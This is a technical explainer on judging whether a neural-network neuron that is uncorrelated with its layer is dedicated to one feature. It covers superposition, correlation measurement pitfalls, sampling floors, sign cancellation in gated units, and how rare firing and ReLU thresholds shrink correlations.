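# Does an uncorrelated neuron represent a single feature? How to judge, and how the inference fails

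## What an uncorrelated neuron is, and what "dedicated to a feature" means

A layer of an artificial neural network consists of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers the layer receives into a single number, its activation. When the network runs on many inputs, each neuron produces a list of activations, one per input. The Pearson correlation between two neurons' lists measures how closely their activations rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A neuron is uncorrelated if its correlation with every other neuron in the layer is near zero over a stated set of inputs.

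Such a neuron interests interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Its activity is uncorrelated with that of its neighbours, which suggests that it is dedicated to one feature of the input. Whether it is depends on what "feature" and "dedicated" mean, and defining either word requires a model of the layer.

### The layer

The standard model of a layer is

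h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the input vector, W a matrix of weights, b a vector of constants (the biases), σ a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and h the vector of activations. Neuron i owns row i of W: it takes a weighted sum of the input with those weights, adds its bias and applies σ.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and does not firmly commit to any. Its experiments on very small networks avoid the problem by using made-up features. Each entry of the input vector x is one feature, equal to 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1. A feature's firing rate, p, is the share of inputs on which it is nonzero,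 and a feature is sparse when p is small. Real features are plausibly sparse, since most texts do not mention any given person.

When each entry of x holds the value of one feature, Wx is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by its feature's value. On any given input, most of these terms are zero. Column j is the direction in which feature j pushes the layer. In a trained language model, x is instead a weighted sum of feature directions, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, so feature j pushes the layer in the direction Wdⱼ. The directions dⱼ are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them.

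The simplest common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is either off or positive. Many current language models use gated units instead. In the SwiGLU variety, each neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A SwiGLU neuron's activation is the product of two factors. The first is the output of Swish, a smoothed ReLU. The second can be positive or negative, so the product can be too. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines twelve open models, all of which have gated units, and ten of which use SwiGLU. A gated neuron can either add its output vector to the network's running state or subtract it, depending on the context.

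Anyone who inspects only the large positive activations of a gated neuron can miss most of what it does, though this approach was reasonable for ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and examined one neuron in the last layer. Its weights suggested mostly positive activations, but in 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the other factor negative, making the activation negative. The neuron's clearest pattern, strong activation where "again" would be a good next word, appeared only when both factors were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), zeroing only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small set of neurons sharply worsened performance on grammar tests.

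### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron is one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Whether a neuron counts as dedicated to one feature depends on where one draws the line around a feature. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in both contexts, so it seems polysemantic only if the two Johns are treated as separate features. Estimates of how common single-feature neurons are depend on the same choice, including the figure from Cammarata, in *Neural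 Networks Are Already Clean*, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

Superposition, by contrast, is a property of a layer. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one linear hidden unit, h = f₁ − f₂. A later layer recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Sparse features can therefore share a unit with little loss if the readout is nonlinear. The ReLU readout preserves a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each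 feature's variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout preserves half, however sparse the features are.

Even so, sharing can make different combinations of features indistinguishable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, placing red, green and blue at 120° to one another in a plane. A dark red then lands on the same point as a medium salmon, which is full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue. If mixtures of all three primaries are excluded, every remaining colour has its own point.

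Researchers proposed superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, but either can occur without the other. If two features each have their own hidden unit and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45°, both units respond to both features. The feature directions are still at right angles and rotating back recovers both features, so by Shi and colleagues' definition nothing is in superposition. A layer that multiplies two inputs u and v can also mix features, because mixing them helps it compute the product. The product equals ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4, and a network can approximate the two squares with separate groups of neurons, each of which depends on both inputs, even though the layer has enough room to represent the two features separately.

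A layer with superposition can still contain monosemantic neurons. For example, two dimensions can represent three features if one feature has a dimension to itself and the other two share the remaining dimension with opposite signs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ten features and five ReLU neurons, and found that the neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became sparser. At some sparsity levels, the same network contained both kinds.

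It is not known how much of the polysemanticity in large trained networks comes from superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured the relative contributions of the competing explanations, and Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image models that made the idea popular. Evidence about superposition in a layer therefore does little to settle whether a particular neuron in it represents a single feature, which requires examining the neuron itself.

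### Why single neurons have a special status

A layer with five neurons has a five-dimensional space of activations, and the neurons are only five of the infinitely many directions in it. The nonlinearity sets these five apart. Without it, one could rotate the activations arbitrarily, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have a network that behaves identically with entirely different "neurons". ReLU prevents this because it acts on each coordinate separately, so the result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after it. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a 45° rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. They add that a privileged basis only makes it possible for features to line up with neurons, and that often they do not.

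For any collection of activation vectors, principal component analysis finds a rotation after which all the coordinates are exactly uncorrelated. In a space without a privileged basis, uncorrelated coordinates can therefore always be found, so they are no evidence about features. An uncorrelated neuron is at least a fact about the network, because the analyst doesn't choose the neuron's direction.

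Some empirical evidence supports treating neurons as natural units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that preserve the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit is fixed at its average value. Sets of neurons, taken immediately after the nonlinearity, were about a hundred times smaller than sets of coordinates from the same layers' outputs, where another matrix has already mixed the neurons together. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference.

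### Three things that go by the name of orthogonality

Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is zero. People apply the word "orthogonal" to three different pairs of vectors in a layer, and an argument can easily start with one pair and end with another.

Orthogonality can describe three different pairs of vectors. The first pair is the activation lists of two neurons across a set of inputs. This pair bears on correlation, but orthogonality is equivalent to zero correlation only after subtracting each neuron's mean. The second pair is two rows of W, which belong to two neurons and are orthogonal when the neurons weight the input in perpendicular directions. The third pair is two columns of W, which belong to two features and are orthogonal when the features push the layer in perpendicular directions. This third sense is the one that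 matters for superposition.

Layers with two features and two neurons are enough to distinguish the three. In the table, the features are independent and either on (1) or off (0). Each neuron applies ReLU to the sum shown, with no bias.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inner product of rows | Inner product of columns | Correlation of activations, p = 0.1 | Correlation of activations, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
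| x₁ | x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 3 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ | 3 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The last two layers show that orthogonal rows do not guarantee orthogonal columns, or vice versa. In the second layer, all rows and columns are orthogonal, but the neurons still correlate at 0.59 when the features are sparse, because both switch on when feature 1 appears alone. Their covariance (the correlation before rescaling) is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). This is zero at p = 0.5, so at that firing rate the two neurons are exactly uncorrelated even though both respond to feature 1. Row and column orthogonality depend only on the weights, but correlation also depends on the inputs, so changing the inputs can create or remove it.

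The first layer illustrates the qualification about means. Over 100 inputs at p = 0.1, the two features are active together once on average. Their activation lists then have an inner product of 1, so they are not orthogonal, but their correlation is zero. If the features were never active together, the lists would be orthogonal and the correlation would be −0.11.

### The two claims inside "dedicated"

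A neuron is dedicated to a feature if it is the only neuron in the layer that carries the feature and it carries no other feature. In the layer model, the first condition means that the feature's column of W has a single nonzero entry, and the second means that the neuron's row has only one.

A neuron can carry only one feature without being the only neuron that carries it, and vice versa. Suppose neuron 1 computes x₁ + x₂ and neuron 2 computes x₂. Neuron 2 carries only feature 2, but neuron 1 carries feature 2 as well. Neuron 1 is the only neuron that carries feature 1, but it also carries feature 2. Each neuron meets only one of the two conditions, so neither is dedicated to a feature.

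Correlation can help show whether other neurons carry the feature, because neurons that share a feature should both change when it does. Write the activations as h₁ = af + u and h₂ = cf + v, where f is the shared feature and u and v are everything else in each neuron. If f, u and v are uncorrelated with one another, the covariance of the two neurons is ac · Var(f). For a feature that varies, this is zero only when a or c is zero, meaning at least one of the neurons does not carry the feature. In the example just given, the correlation is 0.71, so the overlap is easy to detect. Correlation misses the overlap in the table's second layer at p = 0.5 because the activations there do not split up in this way. Feature 2 adds to one neuron and, through the ReLU, silences the other.

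We can't tell from the same algebra whether the neuron carries anything else, although a published argument infers "monosemantic" from "uncorrelated". If neuron 1 alone also carries a second feature g, and g is independent of whatever the other neurons carry, then g adds nothing to the covariance between neuron 1 and any other neuron in the layer. For example, with four independent features, a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ and another that computes x₃ + x₄ have zero correlation, even though each carries two features.

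## Measuring a neuron's correlation with the rest of its layer

The algebra above used exact covariances, but in a trained network an analyst has to estimate them from a finite set of inputs. The choice of inputs and the choice of correlation measure can both change whether a neuron appears uncorrelated.

To measure a neuron's correlation with the rest of its layer, we run the network on N inputs and put the activations in a table H, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. In a language model, an input usually means one token (a word or part of a word) in its context. We delete any column that never changes, such as that of a ReLU neuron that never fires, because its correlation would be zero divided by zero. We then subtract each remaining column's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and compute R = HᵀH/N. Entry (i, j) of R is the Pearson correlation between neurons i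 and j, so row i holds neuron i's correlation with every neuron in the layer. We compare the largest absolute value in that row, excluding the 1 on the diagonal, with the largest that chance would produce.

For 20 million tokens and 10,000 neurons, H would hold 200 billion numbers, but you don't need to store it. Running totals of each neuron's activation and of each product of two activations are enough to compute the correlations, and a layer of that size has only about 50 million distinct pairs of neurons.

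### Choosing the inputs

A neuron's correlation with other neurons depends on the dataset used to measure it. Suppose two neurons are independent within computer code and within prose, but both are on average one standard deviation more active in code. Their correlation is 0.2 over an even mixture of code and prose, but zero over prose alone.

Ordinary web text also leaves out many kinds of input a language model can receive. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for neuron-level findings to be tested on other text: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, odd tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and malicious prompts. The request concerns descriptions of neurons, but it applies equally to correlations, because two neurons that are uncorrelated on news articles may both respond to gibberish.

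In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the other experts do not run. An analyst must therefore choose whether to measure an expert's neurons only on the tokens it receives or to fill in zeros for the rest. Suppose an expert receives 3% of tokens, and two of its neurons are independent on those tokens, each with a mean equal to its standard deviation. Filling in the zeros raises their correlation from 0 to 0.49, entirely because the router switches them on and off together.

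Measuring only on routed tokens has its own drawback, since the router has already sorted them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. A low correlation on routed tokens therefore applies only to a narrow subset of text.

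### What to record, and why to subtract the mean

In a gated layer, "activation" could refer to several numbers. The dataset behind GLUScope, the neuron viewer by Gerstner and Schütze, stores four for each neuron: the gate before and after Swish, the factor the gate multiplies, and the product. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, treat the gate as a scaling factor and record only the factor it multiplies. The product is the better choice here because it is the input to the next weight matrix. The factor alone can be large on inputs where the gate is near zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing.

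The obvious alternative to Pearson correlation is the cosine, which is the inner product of two activation lists divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine leaves the means in, and for common nonlinearities they are positive. Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Activation Functions*, put the average output at the start of training at 0.230 for ReLU, 0.115 for GELU (another smoothed ReLU) and 0.077 for Swish in the networks they built. They also derive what a shared mean does to a layer. If every neuron has mean μ, and Σ is the matrix of covariances, then the matrix of average products between neurons is

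Σ + μ²11ᵀ

where 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. The mean adds the same positive amount to every entry, so every pair of neurons looks somewhat aligned. For two independent ReLU neurons whose inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine is 1/π, or about 0.32. Their correlation is zero.

Measuring the correlation requires subtracting each neuron's mean over inputs from its activations. In their larger experiments, Peng and colleagues instead subtract, on each input, the average over all the neurons in the layer. This suits their purpose of changing how the network trains, but it would not remove the differences between neurons' means.

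Another easy mistake is to compare the rows of H, which correspond to inputs, instead of the columns, which correspond to neurons. Yan and colleagues use "feature decorrelation" as a proxy for monosemanticity, and define it as 1 minus the cosine between the activations from different inputs, which compares rows. Suppose one input activates only neurons 1 and 2, equally, and another activates only neurons 3 and 4. The two rows are orthogonal, so the decorrelation score is perfect, even though neurons 1 and 2 have identical activations.

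### How large a correlation chance produces

Two neurons that are truly independent will still show some correlation in a finite sample. With N independent inputs, its typical size is 1/√N. A neuron in a wide layer has thousands of chances to produce a large value, and the largest of M such values is about √(2 ln M)/√N. For M = 10,000 this gives 4.3/√N, so a neuron with no real relation to its layer should have a largest correlation of about 0.04 on 10,000 inputs. (The formula runs slightly high at this size. The typical maximum is closer to 4.0/√N, which also rounds to 0.04.)

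That sampling floor applies when one neuron, chosen in advance, is compared with the rest of the layer. The maximum over all pairs in the layer is higher. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) proves that it approaches 2√(ln M/N), which is about 0.06 for the same layer and sample. If an analyst scans the whole layer and picks the neuron with the smallest maximum, the choice partly reflects chance, so the analyst should measure that neuron again on fresh inputs.

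A value below the floor could come from independent neurons or from neurons with a small real correlation. On 10,000 inputs, a true correlation of 0.02 is only twice the typical chance value, so it can't be picked out from the other 9,999 correlations. Lowering the floor below 0.01 takes about 185,000 independent inputs.

Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the token count overstates N. The text sample for GLUScope has about 20 million tokens in 45,734 documents, or about 440 per document. Suppose two neurons are unrelated, but each neuron's activations on any two tokens from the same document correlate at 0.3 because the topic persists. The variance of the chance correlation between the neurons then grows by a factor of about 1 + 439 × 0.3², or 40. The 20 million tokens are therefore equivalent to about 500,000 independent ones, and the floor rises from 0.001 to 0.006.

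Extreme activations are a further problem. Take two independent neurons and 10,000 inputs, and suppose that on a single input both activations are 100 times their usual standard deviation. That one input raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5. The mathematical results on chance correlations exclude such cases by assumption. According to *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011), the first proof of the exact distribution of the maximum required the entries to have finite moments of order above 30, a very strong limit on how heavy the tails can be. A neuron that stays near zero and occasionally spikes is a poor fit for that theory. (Rare firing also restricts the values a correlation can take, which the next section covers.)

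Measuring the floor is safer than calculating it. Shifting the target neuron's list of activations by a large random number of tokens, with the end wrapped around to the beginning, pairs each activation with the other neurons' activations on a different document. This removes any real relation but keeps the spikes and the persistence within documents. The largest correlation in the unshifted data can then be compared with the largest correlation from each of a few hundred different shifts.

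### Many small correlations can add up

If a neuron has exactly zero correlation with every other neuron, no linear combination of them predicts it. The covariance between the target h and a weighted sum Σβⱼhⱼ is Σβⱼ Cov(h, hⱼ), and every term in that sum is zero whatever the weights.

"Nearly zero" gives no such guarantee. The relevant quantity is R², the share of the target's variance that the best linear combination of the others accounts for. If r is the list of the target's correlations with the other neurons, and C is the matrix of correlations among those others, then

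R² = rᵀC⁻¹r

When the other neurons are uncorrelated with one another, C⁻¹ drops out and R² is the sum of the squared correlations. Suppose 4,000 such neurons each correlate with the target at 0.015. Then R² = 4,000 × 0.015² = 0.9, so the rest of the layer accounts for 90% of the target's variance. A pairwise test would still classify the target as uncorrelated, because each correlation is well under the floor of 0.04 for 10,000 inputs.

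Two neurons that are nearly copies of each other can together predict a target neuron perfectly, even if each barely correlates with it. Suppose neuron 1 computes g + 0.05t and neuron 2 computes g − 0.05t, where t is the target's activation and g is an independent signal with the same variance. Each neuron's correlation with the target is only about 0.05 in magnitude, but subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels g and leaves 0.1t.

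This can happen in language models because their hidden layers are usually wider than their inputs. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, each neuron's value before the nonlinearity is a weighted sum of the same 768 numbers plus a constant. Any 768 neurons with linearly independent weights therefore determine all the others, and regressing another neuron on them gives an R² of 1. The pairwise correlations can still be small. For random weights and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, they are typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. They cannot all be zero, however. Savushkin, Benkovich and Golubev (2020) prove in *Neural Random Projection* that, under similar conditions, a linear layer with more neurons than inputs must contain at least one correlated pair. The nonlinearity breaks the exact linear dependence, which is one reason to record activations after the nonlinearity is applied.

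Estimating R² takes more data than estimating a single correlation. If an analyst fits a regression on 9,999 other neurons using 20,000 inputs, R² on those same inputs will be about 0.5 even when the target neuron's activations are pure noise. Fitting the weights on one set of documents and computing R² on another avoids this inflation, but the estimate will still be too low if the fitting sample is small. For a neuron with a true R² of 0.9, ordinary regression on normally distributed activations gives a held-out R² of about 0.8 when fitted on 20,000 inputs and 0.89 when fitted on 100,000.

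C has no inverse when there are fewer inputs than neurons. Savushkin and colleagues point out that the same problem affects training methods that try to decorrelate a layer using small batches of data. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, avoids the problem but biases R² somewhat downward. An analyst who calls a neuron uncorrelated should therefore report the held-out R², the largest pairwise correlation, and the number of inputs used for each.

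### Opposite signs can cancel

Correlation can also miss a relationship between gated units because their activations can be positive or negative. Suppose two neurons fire on the same 10% of inputs, each with an activation of 1 or −1, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. The product of their activations is 1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ, so it averages to zero. Each neuron's activation also averages to zero, so the correlation is exactly zero even though the two neurons always fire together.

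Splitting each activation by sign exposes the relationship. Replace each neuron's list h with two lists, h⁺ = max(h, 0) and h⁻ = max(−h, 0), and correlate the parts of one neuron with the parts of the other. In the example, all four correlations equal (1 − p)/(2 − p), where p is the firing rate. At p = 0.1 that is 0.47. They cancel in the original measurement because

Cov(a, b) = Cov(a⁺, b⁺) + Cov(a⁻, b⁻) − Cov(a⁺, b⁻) − Cov(a⁻, b⁺)

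Correlating absolute values is a quicker check and gives 1 in this example, but it doesn't show which sign of each neuron is involved. Splitting also quadruples the number of comparisons to about 40,000, because the target and each of the other 9,999 neurons now have two lists. This raises the floor from 4.3/√N to 4.6/√N.

Both signs probably matter in real models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, have most of their influence at the two extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. A neuron can also respond to different things at each extreme. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with strong positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and strong negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. If a second neuron were positive on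 both, its products with the first would be positive on the English text and negative on the Russian, and the two could cancel unless the activations were split into h⁺ and h⁻.

Two parts are not always enough, because a positive activation can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. This difference mattered for the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B. For neurons like that one, the analyst can make four lists, one for each combination of the factors' signs.

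### Dependence that Pearson correlation misses

Pearson correlation detects only linear relationships, and sign cancellation is one example of this limit. Some work still uses Pearson correlation to test for independence. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) labels two components "synergistic" if their correlation is above one threshold, "antagonistic" if below another, and "independent" if between the two. It would therefore label the two neurons that always fire together "independent".

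Mutual information is a measure that is zero only when two variables really are independent. It compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur by chance:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The mutual information between the two neurons above is 0.47 bits, which is all the information in whether a neuron with a 10% firing rate is on. Real activations are continuous, so mutual information has to be estimated by binning them or using some other approximation, and binning pushes the estimate up. With 20 bins per neuron and 10,000 inputs, the estimate for two independent neurons can be about 0.026 bits. The shifting procedure gives a floor for mutual information too.

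Distance correlation doesn't need bins. It compares two neurons using the gaps between each neuron's activations on every pair of inputs. The method puts each neuron's gaps in a table and adjusts the table so that every row and column averages zero. The average product of matching entries in the two tables, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the square of the distance correlation. Like mutual information, distance correlation is zero with unlimited data only if the variables are independent (given finite means). In the example it is 0.67. Calculating it directly on 10,000 inputs involves about 50 million gaps per neuron, so it makes sense to run it only on neurons that have already passed a check using Pearson correlation.

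Even these measures can miss a relationship when applied to only two neurons at a time. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are each on for half of all inputs, independently, and neuron 3 is on when exactly one of them is. Every pair is independent, so every pairwise measure is zero, even though the first two neurons together determine the third. Detecting this dependence requires a nonlinear model, such as a small neural network, that predicts the target neuron from many of its neighbours at once. The model's held-out accuracy extends the linear R² to nonlinear relationships, as mutual information does for correlation.

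### Correlations in trained networks

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), an early large measurement, found a great deal of correlation between units in two language models, BERT and XLNet. Dalvi and colleagues ran the models on about 44,000 tokens and correlated every unit in each model with every other across all layers, 9,984 units in BERT. They then clustered the units, using 1 − |correlation| as the distance, and kept one unit from each cluster at random. Across a range of language tasks, classifiers trained only on the kept units were as accurate on average as classifiers trained on all of them, even with 85% of the units removed in BERT and 92% in XLNet.

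The units in these clusters are less alike than the word "redundant" suggests. The clustering threshold was a distance of 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, and two units that correlate at 0.3 share only 9% of their variance. The classifiers' accuracy shows that the remaining units were sufficient for those tasks, not that the discarded units were copies. Chance does not plausibly explain the correlations. With 9,984 unrelated units and 44,000 independent tokens, the largest correlation between any two units would be about 0.03. For it to reach 0.3, dependence between tokens would have to reduce the effective sample to about 400.

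With a stricter distance threshold of 0.3, about 95% of clusters contained units from the same layer or adjacent layers. Searching within one layer can therefore find many correlated partners, but a neuron with none in its own layer may have one in an adjacent layer. The units were coordinates of each layer's output, not hidden neurons taken straight after a nonlinearity, so the figures do not carry over directly to such neurons.

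Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small language models, the largest with 57 million non-embedding parameters. They looked for hidden neurons selective for semantic roles, such as who performed an action or when it happened. Neurons selective for the same role correlated with each other at about 0.24, while neurons selective for different roles correlated at about 0.10.

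Their selection method tends to pick correlated neurons. They ran principal component analysis on the activations, kept the components that separated the roles, and took the five neurons with the largest weights on each, up to 20 per layer. A principal component is a direction along which activations vary together, so neurons with large weights on the same one tend to be correlated. The averages of 0.24 and 0.10 therefore cover only the selected neurons, and the typical correlation across the whole layer could be lower. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also uses Pearson correlation, but to match neurons between separately trained models. A neuron can have a close match in another model and no correlated partner in its own.

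## Ruling out rare firing and thresholds as the cause of low correlation

A neuron can be uncorrelated with the rest of its layer because it rarely fires. If features are sparse, we should expect many such neurons. When a neuron fires on one input in a thousand, many of the relationships it could have with other neurons produce a correlation close to zero. A strongly negative bias makes a neuron fire rarely, and it also removes most of the variation that two neurons might share. Rare firing and this loss of shared variation both have to be ruled out before a low correlation is evidence about features.

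### The correlations a rare neuron can have

Take two neurons that are either on (1) or off (0), with firing rates p₁ and p₂, and let q be the share of inputs on which both are on. Their correlation is

(q − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For given rates, only q can vary. It cannot fall below zero or exceed the smaller of the two rates. If the neurons never fire together, q = 0, and when both have the same rate p the formula reduces to −p/(1 − p). If neuron 1 is the rarer of the two and fires only when neuron 2 does, then q = p₁ and the correlation is

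√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

| Rate of neuron 1 | Rate of neuron 2 | Correlation if they never fire together | Correlation if neuron 1 fires only when neuron 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.095 |

The 0.095 in the last row could come from a neuron for mentions of Lisbon and a neuron for place names in general. The place-name neuron fires whenever the Lisbon neuron does, but an analyst who treats any correlation below 0.1 as "near zero" would record the two as unrelated. Two neurons that respond to different words can never fire on the same token, which is the strongest negative relationship their firing rates allow, but at rates of 0.01 their correlation is only −0.01.

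Two neurons that rarely fire can still have a substantial correlation. If each fires 1% of the time and half of their firings coincide, they correlate at 0.49. A rarely firing neuron with no correlated partner therefore probably has no near-copy in the layer. It may still be related to a neuron that fires much more often, or to one that fires only when the rare neuron is off.

The lower limit is visible in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* by Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011). They trained 1,536 spiking units on small patches of natural images, with learning rules that keep each unit's firing rate low and push correlations towards zero. On 30,000 images, the correlations clustered tightly around zero, and the distribution stopped abruptly on the negative side, which they attribute to the low firing rate. Together the units fired about 75 spikes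 per patch, or 0.05 each, which puts the lower limit at about −0.05.

Real activations also vary in size, which moves both limits. If two neurons have non-negative activations that are never positive together, their correlation is −(μ₁/σ₁)(μ₂/σ₂), where μ is a neuron's mean and σ its standard deviation. Variation in size raises σ relative to μ, so the lower limit moves even closer to zero. At a rate of 0.01 with exponentially distributed sizes, the lower limit is −0.005. But the upper limit can rise. If the place-name neuron has an activation of 10 on Lisbon and 1 on every other name, its correlation with an on/off Lisbon neuron is 0.72 instead of 0.095.

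Exclusion is hard to detect in small samples. On 10,000 inputs, two independent neurons with firing rates of 0.01 fire together only once on average, so never seeing them fire together is weak evidence that they exclude each other. Complete exclusion at these rates gives a correlation of about −0.01, which exceeds the sampling floor in magnitude only with about 185,000 inputs. At rates of 0.001, the correlation is about −0.001, and detecting it needs more than 18 million inputs.

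Rare firing can also make unrelated neurons look correlated. Two neurons with rates of 0.001 each fire about ten times in 10,000 inputs, and a single shared firing gives them a correlation of about 0.1. This happens by chance in about 1% of pairs, so a neuron with 10,000 equally rare neighbours would have a chance correlation of this size with about 100 of them. The formula's floor of 0.04 is far too low here, and the shifting procedure is a better guide.

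### How a threshold shrinks a correlation

Assume that two ReLU neurons' weighted sums follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that both biases are zero. After the ReLU, the correlation is

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1] / (π − 1)

After the ReLU, an input correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.43, and −0.5 becomes −0.31. Two neurons with exactly opposite inputs correlate at only −0.47. If the neurons only switch on and off, their correlation is (2/π) arcsin ρ, where ρ is the input correlation, so 0.5 becomes 0.33.

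The loss follows a general rule. If both neurons apply the same nonlinearity to normally distributed inputs, the output correlation is

c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + c₃ρ³ + …

where the coefficients depend on the nonlinearity, are never negative and add up to 1. The output correlation is therefore a weighted average of ρ and its higher powers, and its magnitude cannot exceed that of ρ. Negative correlations shrink more because the even powers are positive and cancel part of the odd ones. Making the bias more negative moves weight from c₁ to the higher powers. For a ReLU, c₁ is 0.73 at zero bias but only 0.09 when the bias is −2 standard deviations of the weighted sum.

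| Bias (standard deviations) | Firing rate | Output if ρ = 0.5 | Output if ρ = 0.2 | Output if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.16 | −0.31 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.31 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.013 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.06 | 0.005 | −0.0007 |

At a bias of −2, an input correlation of 0.2 produces an output correlation below the floor for 10,000 inputs. Input correlations of −0.5 and −1 produce almost exactly the same output correlation, because in both cases the neurons practically never fire together. We therefore can't tell moderate opposition from perfect opposition using the output correlation.

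Gating lowers correlation more than a plain ReLU does. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can replace Swish with a ReLU and assume the gates are independent of the other factors. If two neurons' gates correlate at 0.5 and their other factors also correlate at 0.5, the products correlate at 0.30, compared with 0.43 for plain ReLU neurons. If the other factors are uncorrelated, the products are uncorrelated too, even when the gates are identical.

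These results depend on the normal distribution. Savushkin and colleagues point out that an activation function can also increase correlation. It does so in the earlier layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where sparse features make the neurons correlate only after the ReLU. An analyst can check whether the nonlinearity raises or lowers correlations in a given layer by computing them before and after it. If a neuron clearly correlates with others before the nonlinearity but with none after it, the threshold is hiding a shared input.

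### Evidence from the retina and the cortex

Biological neurons also fire only above a threshold, and neuroscientists have measured how this affects correlation. The firing of the retina's ganglion cells is much less correlated than the light at neighbouring points in a natural scene. The classical explanation is that each cell responds to the difference between the light at the centre of its receptive field (the patch of the scene it responds to) and the light around that centre, which cancels what the two have in common.

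In the salamander retina, this subtraction explains less of the low correlation than the cells' nonlinear response does. Under a flickering pattern with the correlations of natural scenes, cells 300 micrometres apart are 92% less correlated than they would be if each only added up the light at its centre. Subtracting the surroundings accounts for about a quarter of that reduction, and random variation in firing for about 15%. The remaining 60% or so comes from the nonlinear response, which has a high threshold and keeps the cells silent most of the time. The nonlinearity also removes almost all of the negative correlation between cells that prefer light and cells that prefer dark, as expected from the table above.

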